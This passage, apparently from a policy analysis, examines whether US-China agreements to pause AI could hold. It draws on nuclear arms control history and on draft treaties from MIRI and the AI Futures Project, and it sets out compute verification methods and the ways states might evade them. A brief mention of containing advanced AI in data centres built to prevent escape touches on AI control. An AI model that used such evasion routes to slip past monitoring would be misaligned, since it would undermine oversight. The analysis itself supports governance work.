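Matched safety research helps because only a country that keeps the agreement gets the full benefit. In the simulation, it cuts the risk after a 36-month pause by about a third, from 2.3 to 1.6 percent. Gan applies the same proportional cut to the 10 percent risk in the game, which raises the value of compliance from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating becomes less tempting and each side will pay more for monitoring, so a window of 5.44 months is enough. Inspectors would also have to check the safety work, but the deal would still last longer if this added less than 27 percent to the cost of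 monitoring.

### Why closer rivals have less time

A follower that depends on diffusion from the leader slows down as it catches up with a halted leader, while one that relies on its own research speeds up as its compute grows. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, started six months behind and learned nothing from the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which would cost more than the deal is worth. An agreement could begin only if monitoring became much cheaper. At half the price, a window of 3.45 months would be enough.

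Smaller differences matter too. If diffusion supplied 61 percent of the follower's initial progress instead of 81 percent, catching up would take 9.1 months and the deal would hold only until month 8. In the main example, the follower's own research equals only what 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would produce. If China's own research is stronger than that, the deal would stop holding sooner than Gan's main dates suggest.

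If two countries have equally capable AI, whichever cheats first is immediately ahead, so a deal between them can work only if a small lead is not decisive. The agreement would hold until month 12.4 if a breakout mattered only after 12 months' worth of full-speed progress, but it could never begin if six months' worth were enough.

A leader can widen the window by protecting its secrets. Halving diffusion lengthens the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter, roughly what chip restrictions might do, lengthens it to 13.5. But a follower that expects to do badly in a race gets less from a deal that preserves the leader's advantage, so it has more reason to cheat. If the leader expected 55 percent of control instead of half, the agreement would end in month 10.8. Gan calculates the two effects separately, so it is unclear which would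 be larger.

### What the dates depend on

No evidence supports the values Gan assigns to survival, control or the cost of monitoring. A government that cared less about control would be less tempted to cheat, so the deal could last longer.

A very high risk of catastrophe can stop an agreement from holding, because the leader's threat to restart the race is not believable. In Gan's scenario, unpaced development by the leader alone carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, a figure that the AI Futures Project offered only "for the sake of example". The agreement game uses much lower risks of 10, 20 and 40 percent. When Gan puts the scenario's risks into the game, the leader would at first rather let a breakout succeed than restart such a dangerous race, so no amount of monitoring deters the follower. After six months of safety research, a race is survivable enough for the threat to work,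 and the deal holds from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

A lower risk of catastrophe does not solve the problem. If unpaced development carried a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, the threat to restart would be believable from the first day, but the pause would be worth less to both sides. At the baseline cost of monitoring, the deal would last about three days. At half that cost, it would last 5.3 months.

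Gan also assumes that the follower always has 12 months to respond if the leader cheats, although the leader's compute grows too. If that window shrank as well, and a breakout by the leader became decisive after 12 months' worth of full-speed progress, the deal would end in month 12.4. If a breakout became decisive only after the leader completed the whole 18 months of development, the deal would still end in month 18.9.

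Another assumption is that a country loses its strategic position as soon as its rival overtakes it. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule after 36 months and still finishes first, in month 39.6. The dates therefore apply only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because a country could use it to attack.

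The model's cost of monitoring includes only money and effort, and leaves out the risk that inspectors might learn secrets. Governments would count that risk as a further cost, and doubling the cost of monitoring is enough to prevent the deal.

Gan also assumes that inspectors never raise false alarms. If real inspectors raised one every three years on average, and each false alarm restarted the race, about 40 percent of agreements would collapse before month 18.9 even though both sides had complied.

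Some omissions make the model too pessimistic. It covers one round of decisions at a time, so governments cannot renegotiate or build a record of compliance. It also omits the possibility that verification technology will improve during the pause.

The window shrinks whatever the payoffs or the level of risk, because a late breakout is faster than an early one as long as AI does not advance and compute keeps growing. Greater reliance on the follower's own research also shortens the window, whatever the payoffs. The exact figures in months are much less certain, and with some plausible inputs a deal could not start at all.

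### How a pause might end

Growing compute shortens the window, so a limit on new chips would be the most direct way to make an agreement last. It would also make the end of the agreement safer. The AI Futures Project warns that compute kept out of AI development during a pause is "dry tinder" that could produce a very fast burst of progress if the deal collapsed. The project's draft agreement, Plan A, includes a five-year pause, far longer than Gan's main example would support without extra safeguards.

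Inspections can become dangerous late in a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* predicts that inspections will calm both sides as long as they show that nobody is close to AGI. Later, inspections may show the lagging country that its rival is about to win, and that country might then rush out an unsafe system of its own.

The paper's remedy is to share the prize, so that coming second is less of a disaster. In the earlier example with a harm of 10, moving just over 15 of the winner's 100 to the loser would be enough to make mutual caution stable. But the winner would have to hand over the loser's share after winning, when, by Fearon's logic, nobody could make it keep the promise.

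## What nuclear arms control teaches and where the comparison fails

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to put the technology under international control. That offer failed, but later nuclear agreements held for decades between governments that deeply distrusted each other. These agreements are the best reason to think that rivals could also agree to limit AI.

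### The Baruch Plan

The American offer was based on a government report by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, who proposed an international authority that would own all fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can fuel a bomb. They doubted that inspectors alone could police national programmes, according to a history by the Y-12 National Security Complex, the plant that enriched uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. Bernard Baruch, who presented the plan to the United Nations, added penalties for violators and insisted that no country could veto them.

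The two governments then disagreed about who should move first. The United States would give up its bombs in stages, as each part of the control system was put in place. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the bomb before any serious talks. Neither side changed its position in six months of debate, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. At the end of December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council kept the plan from taking effect, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. Both countries had continued their weapons programmes during the talks, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

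The order of the steps mattered because of the commitment problem. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and stop its bomb project first, then trust the United States to disarm later. American scientists would still have had the knowledge to build a bomb, which Soviet scientists would have lacked. Better terms might not have helped, because Stalin had ordered a crash programme within weeks of Hiroshima. But a country that leads in AI would face the same difficulty if it offered to share its systems once inspections were working, because its rival would have to accept second place before knowing whether the leader would keep its promise.

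### Inspecting nuclear material

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 let the five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons keep them, while the other members promised not to acquire any. These other members accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and in return can get help with civilian nuclear technology.

The routine inspections resemble an audit. Each country declares what nuclear material it has and where, and inspectors visit to count, weigh and sample it. They come every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material, so that they would notice missing material before anyone could make it into a weapon. For the most sensitive material, they aim for a 90 to 95 percent chance of detecting a diversion. The agency's verification budget for 2022 was about $150 million, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*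 (Baker, 2023).

Baker finds no case of a state trying to divert a bomb's worth of material from an inspected site. Cheaters built secret sites instead. Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria all did so while under routine inspection, and the IAEA failed to notice. Iraq used buildings next to ones that inspectors were visiting. The agency learned how close Iraq had come to a bomb only after the 1991 Gulf War. The treaty's negotiators had apparently assumed that intelligence agencies would find any secret plants, and that governments would never accept inspectors with wider access.

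The discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program led governments to accept stricter inspections. Under the Additional Protocol, which the IAEA drew up in response, inspectors can ask to visit undeclared sites at 24 hours' notice. Baker knows of no major failure of this stronger system, but it has hardly been tested, because Iran is the only country known to have pursued a weapon under it. The system also depends on tips from national intelligence agencies, and it is slow. The IAEA's report for 2021 lists 60 of the 132 countries with the protocol as still being checked for hidden activity. Such delays are tolerable when a bomb takes years to build. A country can also escape its obligations by leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, as North Korea announced it was doing in 2003, three years before its first nuclear test.

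Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception* that countries let foreign inspectors in partly because inspecting a civilian reactor reveals little about a country's military forces. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use the inspectors to steal industrial secrets. But they also saw that inspections would prove to the Soviet Union that West Germany was not building a bomb, which would give the Soviets less reason to attack. Inspections can therefore weaken the motive for a preventive attack, as long as there is nothing alarming for the inspectors to find.

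### Counting missiles

The superpowers took longer to limit their own weapons. In 1964 they discussed a freeze on long-range missiles, but the Soviet Union refused the inspections the United States demanded. American satellites could already photograph the launch sites, but the photographs could not show whether a rocket would carry a satellite or a warhead, because the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch pads as the military. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, which were clearly distinguishable from space launch sites.

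The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced two agreements in 1972. One limited missile defences and the other froze the number of missile launchers, and each side checked the other's compliance by satellite. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, credit better satellites for the talks' success, while Vaynman and Volpe later gave more weight to the use of missile silos. Both were probably necessary, since satellites can be used to count only what analysts can recognise. The people involved didn't all need the same motive. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, finds that President Nixon's negotiators pursued disarmament and stability while also seeking an advantage.

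SALT I also failed to stop either arsenal from growing, because it capped launchers but not warheads. In 1970, during the talks, the United States had begun deploying missiles that each carried several warheads for separate targets. A cap on AI chips could fail in the same way if developers kept getting more out of each chip.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 covered smaller missiles on mobile launchers, which satellites could easily miss. American negotiators first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", but dropped the demand when their own government realised it could not let Soviet inspectors into its most sensitive factories. They then proposed access to a single missile plant, where a sensor could detect whether a missile leaving the gate was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles. Both sides understood that some cheating might still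 go undetected.

Soviet leaders under Mikhail Gorbachev had also changed their minds, concluding that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. According to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman's recent book argues that domestic political change can make arms control possible.

START I (1991) and New START (2010) extended inspections to long-range missiles. Under New START, inspectors counted the warheads on a missile through soft covers that hid their design. Across these two treaties and the INF Treaty, Baker finds only one accusation of serious secret cheating. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a missile that the INF Treaty banned, but it did not withdraw from the treaty until 2019. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, complains that Washington is typically "loath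 to call out and seriously act upon" violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. The United States could wait five years to act on a medium-range missile, but in Gan's model of an AI pause, the leader has at most 12 months to respond.

In 2021 the United States and Russia extended New START for five years. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026. By then the INF Treaty and agreements on conventional forces and on surveillance flights had already collapsed, as the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* recounts. The governments no longer wanted to cooperate, even though inspectors still knew how to count the missiles.

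### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons but does not provide for inspections. In *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, Trager (2022) writes that cheating seemed to matter less because some powerful countries thought these weapons were less effective than others they had.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation with tens of thousands of employees. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only when a senior scientist, Vladimir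 Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

Even inspectors might have missed the Soviet germ weapons programme, because the equipment that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon. The Biological Weapons Convention is therefore a closer precedent for AI than any missile treaty, since a laboratory training a better chatbot and one trying to start an intelligence explosion may use the same chips, staff and code. The AI project would at least need a great deal of electricity, which might help others detect it. But the Soviet programme never gave Moscow power over its rivals, so they could survive being deceived for most of two decades. An intelligence explosion might give the country that started it such power.

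Trager argues that the convention was still useful, since hardly any government now claims to have biological weapons and scientists can't admit to working on them. A similar stigma could discourage many countries from building dangerous AI, but it would offer little protection against one government that believed succeeding once, in secret, would make it dominant.

### When inspections are dangerous

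Coe and Vaynman use a formal model to explain why rivals so rarely agree to limit arms. Inspections must reveal enough to reassure one side without revealing so much that they endanger the other, and often no arrangement does both.

Their model begins with a state that could secretly build a new weapon. Let λ be its chance of finishing the weapon in a given period, τ the chance that its rival notices an unfinished attempt, and k the cost of trying. G is what the state gains by finishing the weapon, compared with being caught. S is what a deal saves the two sides together, compared with an arms race or war. If the states care about the future almost as much as the present, a deal can hold when

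[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k.

The left side is the largest reward the rival can offer for compliance, multiplied by the chance that the cheater loses it. The right side is the expected gain from cheating.

Suppose G is 100, S is 10 and k is 1. If the cheater has a 5 percent chance of finishing in each period, a 37 percent chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. If the chance of finishing is 10 percent, the chance of detection must be 89 percent. Above 11 percent, even perfect detection fails to deter cheating, because the cheater is too likely to finish before anyone can respond. AI that speeds up its own development would raise λ, and the prospect of a decisive advantage would raise G.

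More inspections make violations easier to detect, but they can also help an enemy. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes, but it kept obstructing UN inspectors. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein did this to protect himself. The United States was trying to overthrow him, the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams, and the office that had concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, which contributed to the 2003 invasion.

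A government might keep inspectors out of an AI laboratory even if it had no secret breakthrough to hide, because it feared they would find the cooling systems and security flaws that a saboteur needs to know about. That fear would be reasonable if rivals were openly preparing to sabotage each other's projects, as MAIM requires. A neutral inspection agency could help in theory, but the CIA's conduct in Iraq gives governments a reason to distrust one.

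Vaynman and Volpe argue that this conflict between reassurance and safety is less severe when outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and when the technology has only a few uses, so that inspectors learn little beyond what they came to check. Battleships were easy to tell from civilian ships, and the naval powers of the 1920s limited them without any inspections. They could not agree to limit aircraft, because a factory that made airliners could soon make bombers.

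In a review of 24 arms technologies, Vaynman and Volpe found almost no agreements on technologies that failed both tests. The exception was the Biological Weapons Convention, which had severe verification problems. The superpowers also held three unsuccessful rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons between 1978 and 1989. Soviet negotiators wanted to count the Space Shuttle as one, since a spacecraft that can repair a satellite can also wreck one. The Americans said the Shuttle was not a weapon but struggled to find a way to prove it.

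Vaynman and Volpe also expect AI to fail both tests. In their chapter for Kreps and colleagues, they propose that the leading states and companies form a cartel to keep military AI recognisable, for example by requiring separate hardware and networks for it. Companies might join to keep their access to valuable markets. Such rules could make later treaties on AI-enabled weapons easier to verify, but they would do little about an intelligence explosion, which could begin in a civilian laboratory.

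### Where AI is easier to control and where it is harder

In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) defend the nuclear comparison because they consider the dangers similar in scale and because no other field has such a long record of hostile superpowers agreeing on limits that each could check. Vaynman and Volpe call the idea of an "IAEA for AI" fundamentally flawed, because inspectors would probably have to see algorithms and training data. Baker, however, argues that with enough preparation, checking large training runs would be no harder than problems that nuclear negotiators have already solved.

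Baker considers inspections that would count chips and check devices built into them, whereas Vaynman and Volpe consider inspections of the AI itself. Counting chips is much closer to what the IAEA does, but it can only detect dangers that require many chips.

A large data centre is about as easy to find as a reactor, but the model it produces is much harder to track. Inspectors can detect uranium enrichment from the particles it releases, but Baker sees no obvious equivalent for AI. Fujimoto and Benz add that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts can check independently. Experts do not yet agree to the same extent on any test of a model's behaviour.

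AI may be easier than nuclear weapons to control through scarce inputs. Many countries have uranium, but a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips. Baker considers the chip supply more concentrated than the supply of nuclear material. Vaynman and Volpe disagree, pointing out that DeepSeek built competitive models despite American export controls. Baker is right that chip production is concentrated, but DeepSeek's success shows how much a company can do with limited access to it. Better algorithms may also make chip controls less effective, whereas a bomb will always need a minimum amount of plutonium.

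Private ownership makes AI harder to control, though perhaps not by much. Governments ran the early nuclear programmes themselves, whereas companies now lead in AI and have their own reasons to race. But the IAEA has long inspected private nuclear plants. Chemical companies lobbied to protect their trade secrets during the talks on the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, and governments still agreed to inspections.

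The civilian value of AI is a bigger obstacle. A country could give up nuclear weapons and keep nuclear electricity, but an AI model that might help design a weapon may also help design medicines. Limiting only military AI would therefore require inspectors to tell military systems from civilian ones, which Vaynman and Volpe think they can't do. A pause on all the most advanced AI would avoid this problem, because inspectors would not need to know what a system was for.

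Coe and Vaynman describe a similar possibility for the period between the world wars. The great powers could have made limits on their armies easier to check by banning all motor vehicles, but that would have meant giving up civilian cars and lorries too. An AI pause would require a smaller sacrifice if people could keep using existing systems, but the sacrifice would grow with every year of lost progress.

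Governments also fear AI less than they feared nuclear weapons. Nuclear negotiators knew what had happened to Hiroshima, while the worst dangers of AI remain partly speculative. An accident might change that, just as the discovery of Iraq's nuclear programme led to stronger inspections. Weisiger is less sure in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, because the false alarms and technical failures of the Cold War did not obviously make governments more open to arms control. The danger of losing control of AI should in principle create a stronger shared interest than nuclear weapons did, but only among governments that believe the danger is real.

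### Whether negotiators could keep up

AI is harder to control than nuclear weapons most clearly because it advances so quickly. SALT I took about 30 months to negotiate, from November 1969 to May 1972. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, AI time horizons would double more than eight times in that period and grow roughly 300-fold. If a model can complete tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours today, its successor at the end of that period could complete tasks that take about four years of full-time work. This is an extrapolation rather than a forecast, and Naam's evidence suggests that performance in real work is improving more slowly. But even if the doubling time were twice as long, time horizons would grow 18-fold.

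Some governments have negotiated faster.

| Agreement | Length of the final negotiations | Growth in AI time horizons over the same period |
|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty (1963) | 10 days | 7 percent |
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | 9 months | 6-fold |
| New START (2010) | 11 months | 8-fold |
| SALT I (1972) | 30 months | About 300-fold |

The short negotiating times don't include a lot of earlier work. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had already spent nearly five years in failed talks on a test ban. They reached agreement quickly in the summer after the Cuban missile crisis, partly by leaving out underground tests, the only kind for which a ban would have required inspectors. New START adapted inspections that the United States and Russia already knew from START I.

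The Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, built on a general agreement from 1985. Its members can tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers without ratifying a new treaty. An AI agreement would need a similar way to update its limits, because a limit based on today's models could be out of date before it took effect.

Baker draws the same lesson from nuclear inspections, where every strong system grew out of a weaker one that gave governments experience and legal authority. The IAEA began with research reactors, and the superpowers inspected medium-range missiles before long-range ones. Baker therefore recommends setting up a limited system for AI early, with rules that governments can expand quickly if they become more worried. This is probably the most useful lesson from the nuclear record because rivals could act on it before they agree on how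 dangerous AI is, though they would still have to start well before a crisis.

The UN talks on autonomous weapons show how slowly negotiations can move when many governments have to agree. The talks work by consensus, so any country can hold them up. Most countries favour rules for such weapons, but Trager recounts that by December 2021, after eight years, governments had found almost no common ground and could barely agree on ten more days of discussion. Some governments are also unlikely to accept the intrusive monitoring that a reliable treaty would need. The United States and China could move faster by negotiating on their own, but other countries would then be free to continue.

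Rivals could also pause work while they negotiate. In November 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union suspended nuclear tests during their negotiations, without a treaty or inspectors. The suspension lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 with a series so large that its scientists must have prepared it in advance. An informal halt to AI development could likewise give negotiators time, though by Gan's reasoning it would become less stable as both sides added chips.

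## Draft AI treaties and how compliance could be checked

Nuclear treaties mostly limited things that both sides could count, such as missile launchers. Anyone drafting an AI treaty has to decide what to count and explain how each side would catch the other cheating. Two groups have worked out proposals in enough detail to judge. MIRI, a nonprofit that warns of the dangers of superintelligence, has drafted a ban that could last for decades. The AI Futures Project wants the United States and China to slow down together and reach superintelligence in about 2040.

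### MIRI's draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The two countries would initially hold the only seats on its Executive Council, and either could veto any decision. A technical body would handle routine work, and its director could immediately change the treaty's limits for up to 30 days if waiting would be dangerous.

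The main limit is on the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of what DeepSeek used for its V3 model. A developer planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP must submit the code and data in advance and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs need no permission. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP covers further training of models that existed before the treaty, because many of these are free to download and nobody could recall them. Scher and colleagues would rather limit models' capabilities, but nobody can reliably predict those before training.

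Governments can enforce such limits only if they know where the chips are. Under the draft, anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips would have to keep their chips at a declared site open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They need about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴, so a smaller owner could hardly break the ban in secret. Owners could keep their chips and run existing models on them. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre, and members would normally refuse to sell any to countries outside the treaty.

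Better algorithms could get around a limit on computation, so the draft also restricts research. The restrictions cover work on more efficient ways to train general-purpose AI, training spread over many small sites, and better AI chips. The technical body would ban some of this work and supervise the rest. Members could not fund, teach or publish the banned research. Research on particular uses, such as diagnosing disease, would continue.

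Enforcement starts with sanctions and visa bans. If those fail, a member could sabotage the offending project, seize its chips or, as a last resort, bomb it. The attacker would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. This is close to MAIM, except that all members agree beforehand on what justifies an attack. It is hard to believe that a nuclear power would keep that promise after its data centres were hit.

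Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in 2025 to sign the treaty, that the United States would give up its lead, and that secret state projects might escape detection. They believe the limits would work if governments adopted them immediately, but warn that new ways of developing AI could make the limits useless.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues controls the training of new models much more tightly than the use of existing ones, because the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to do much to advance superintelligence themselves. That assumption is weaker now that AI does a growing share of the leading laboratories' research. A treaty signed today would therefore also have to monitor what people use existing models for, which Scher and colleagues expected to require more invasive inspections.

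### Plan A

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. It is a year-by-year story about what governments should do, not a forecast. In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the United States and China had not stepped in.

The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), who wrote some of the scenario, describes it unofficially in *Introducing Plan A*. The American government in the story makes only good decisions, while other governments pursue their own interests and cheat when it benefits them. China still agrees to a deal because it also fears disruption and, since it is losing the race, would benefit from an enforced tie.

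*Executive summary: AI 2040 (Plan A)* describes a deal between two countries that would begin with a temporary pause in research that makes AI more capable. Each country would publicly declare its computing power. The two governments would take joint control of chip production and trace the chips that companies have already sold, 98.5 percent of which the AI Futures Project estimates they could find. The chips would then go to licensed data centres, called whitesites, where the other country's auditors could check what they were running.

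Development would resume in the early 2030s. Companies such as OpenAI and Alibaba would train and sell better models inside the audited data centres, up to a ceiling that both countries would raise at the same time. In the mid-2030s, when AI had reached the level of the most brilliant humans, the countries would pause again. They would keep these systems in data centres built to prevent escape and use them to work on making superintelligence safe. In the story the work succeeds, and superintelligence follows in 2040. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with the project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, write that the pause could continue indefinitely if the work failed.

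MIRI's draft forbids publishing dangerous methods, whereas Plan A tries to slow the search for better algorithms but requires the ideas to be "totally transparent to the public". Plan A warns that secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to judge the risks.

### From counting chips to questioning people

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the University of Oxford, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) asked which AI agreements governments could check even if developers could train models across many small data centres, algorithms improved fast, and armies used AI for secret work. They concluded that nobody can yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but that a few years of serious effort would probably make it possible. Rules for AI weapons would remain very hard to check, mainly because armies guard them closely.

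Chips are the natural starting point because, unlike data and algorithms, they are physical objects that few companies can make. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors for AI. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and location of computing power among the things inspectors could check now or soon. Sales records show where most chips went, and satellites can pick out the largest data centres by their heat and electrical substations. Small clusters are much harder to find. Scher and colleagues set out how quickly governments would have to start monitoring clusters of each size.

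| Size of cluster (H100s) | Time it needs for a banned run of 10²⁴ FLOP | Under monitoring by | Most useful ways to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 | Satellite images, electricity use, sales records |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Sales records, inspections, whistleblowers |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | Sales records, inspections, monitoring of the black market |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | The same, but less reliably |

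The treaty text is stricter than this timetable, since it gives governments 120 days to register every cluster above the limit. Two years is probably more realistic for the smallest clusters, because a hundred H100s draw about 70 kilowatts, which would not stand out in a large office building. Sales records also have gaps, because smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. A delay of a few months would not be disastrous, since developers had already trained dozens of models above the 10²⁴ limit by 2025, but a cluster that stayed hidden for years would be much more dangerous.

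Once a government has declared a site, inspectors can count the chips, seal the equipment and install cameras, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants. They also need access to undeclared sites. Under MIRI's draft, a country must open a suspected site within 24 hours of the Executive Council's order, up to 20 times a year. But the council acts only by consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of their own territory. A dispute over the Soviet Union's veto helped to defeat the Baruch Plan, and MIRI's draft avoids that dispute by leaving the veto in place. If one country blocked an inspection, the other would have to rely on its own spies to judge whether it was hiding something.

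Inspectors must then find out what the chips are doing, because the same chips can run an old model or train a new one. One crude approach is to slow the connections between groups of chips. During training, the chips constantly exchange corrections to the whole model, while a model answering questions mostly sends text. If each group could send only 10 megabytes a second, one full round of corrections to a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) would take more than a day to send, at one byte per parameter. The limit would be less effective against training methods that send corrections rarely or in compressed form, and developers are already improving these methods.

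MIRI's working paper *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a more precise approach, which records the data going in and out. Network taps on the cables compute a hash of everything that passes. A hash is a short code that anyone can recompute from the original data but that does not reveal the data. Inspectors later choose some records at random, and the operator must give the original data to an isolated computer, which repeats the calculation and checks that the results match. If the operator substitutes different data, the hash will be wrong.

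Random checks can expose a large violation even if they cover only a small share of the work. If inspectors rerun 1 percent of the records and a banned project has to falsify 500 of them, its chance of escaping is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1 percent. But a matching result proves only that the declared program ran, so inspectors also need a list of approved models and programs. Without one, they would have to work out from unfamiliar code whether it was secretly training a model.

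Harack and colleagues propose putting the checking computers in a neutral data centre that the rivals build and guard together, so that neither could read the other's data. They also see a use for "confidential computing", a feature of some leading AI chips that can prove what code ran without revealing the data. Using it alongside network taps would give inspectors two independent sources of evidence.

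People could expose a secret data centre where no monitoring devices have been installed. Such a site needs electricians, cooling engineers and chip dealers as well as researchers, and any of them might report it. MIRI's draft treaty cancels confidentiality agreements that would prevent them from doing so, and offers them and their families asylum. Harack and colleagues would not let a treaty depend mainly on human sources, because they can be unreliable and may pose security risks. But governments could set up this kind of monitoring comparatively quickly.

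| Method | What exists now | Time still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, electricity data, sales records | In use | None |
| Inspectors, seals and cameras | In use at nuclear sites | Mainly time to negotiate access |
| Confidential computing | On sale in some AI chips | More research on resisting attacks by governments |
| Network taps and repeated calculations | Prototypes | Several months to two years |
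| Neutral data centre | Outline designs | Probably a few years |
| New chips with built-in treaty controls | Early research | Two to five years to develop, then about four to replace older chips |

The shorter estimates assume funding for intensive work that has barely begun. Amodo Design, a hardware firm building prototypes for Plan A, identified 17 pieces of engineering needed for network taps and repeated calculations, and rated only four as active. Wiping the memory of a rack of chips, which would keep banned work from surviving between checks, took about a day in the firm's first test. *If you can't trust then verify*, a plain-language guide to the system, warns that many pieces still need extensive work.

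If AI automates its own research in 2027, as the AI Futures Project expects, much of this equipment will arrive too late. As a fallback, MIRI's draft requires owners to switch off any chips whose activity inspectors cannot determine. Inspectors could confirm that the chips are off with today's technology, but the rule would shut down services that companies and their customers depend on, so governments would probably accept it only if they were badly frightened.

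### Ways around the limits

Progress in algorithms may be the most serious weakness. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued under a treaty, in just over four years a training run of 10²² FLOP would achieve what one of 10²⁴ FLOP achieves now. Sixteen H100s could complete the smaller run in a week, and it would not need permission. A single discovery can also bring a sudden jump. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of ordinary progress. MIRI would ban research on algorithms and lower the limits if it continued anyway, while Plan A would slow the research and finish the job before small machines become dangerous.

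The same problem affects Plan A's estimate for hidden chips. The AI Futures Project calculates that a country that hid 1.5 percent of its computing power would need more than a decade to turn it into a decisive strategic advantage. But at the historical rate of algorithmic progress, in less than four years 1.5 percent of today's chips could do as much as all of them can now. If the deal slowed progress so that the computation needed for a given result halved only every two years, the same gain would take 12 years. This comparison is rough because nobody knows how much computation superintelligence requires, but it shows how heavily the estimate depends on slowing research. A hidden project could also use every improvement that Plan A requires researchers to publish.

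Some AI research needs hardly any chips, so MIRI's draft would also have governments keep track of researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced work. Governments could interview them, follow their careers and place auditors in suspicious organisations. MIRI concedes that a few people with ordinary computers might still escape notice. A newer problem is that tracking researchers would miss AI agents. If existing models can do useful AI research, a small team could do the work of a large one, and inspectors would learn little from its size.

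Inspections also give a rival a chance to spy. MIRI's draft forbids inspectors from taking data away, and Harack and colleagues' neutral data centre is meant to reveal only whether a country broke the rules. Such a system can protect a model better than it can protect an idea. If inspectors' equipment could leak at most 1,000 bits a second, copying a model with a trillion parameters would take about 250 years, but copying a page describing a new training method would take about 16 seconds.

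For military and intelligence sites, the draft suggests more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors. Governments would probably insist on this, but they would also be most likely to run a secret project at these sites. Keeping chips at known sites also makes the chips easier to sabotage. The draft treats this as an advantage because a country is less likely to break the treaty if others can quickly disable its chips.

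### Whether Plan A is too ambitious or too permissive

Plan A starts with an American president who recognises the danger in time and offers China a deal. The leading country has more to lose from an enforced tie than the one behind it, so the politics may be harder in Washington than in Beijing. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* lists seven ways the plan could fail, beginning with the collapse of the initial treaty, and reports that the authors think the plan is politically feasible but are not fully confident. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* predicts that trying to follow the plan would fail to achieve its goals and would also cause harm. Asked about making AI safe, Kokotajlo answered, "No, we are not going to solve these problems in time."

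Alexander defends the plan by arguing that political change happens in crises and favours whoever has a plausible plan ready. That is a good reason to work out the details now, but it doesn't make the plan likely to happen. The verification equipment would also have to be nearly ready before the crisis, when the political will to pay for it is weakest.

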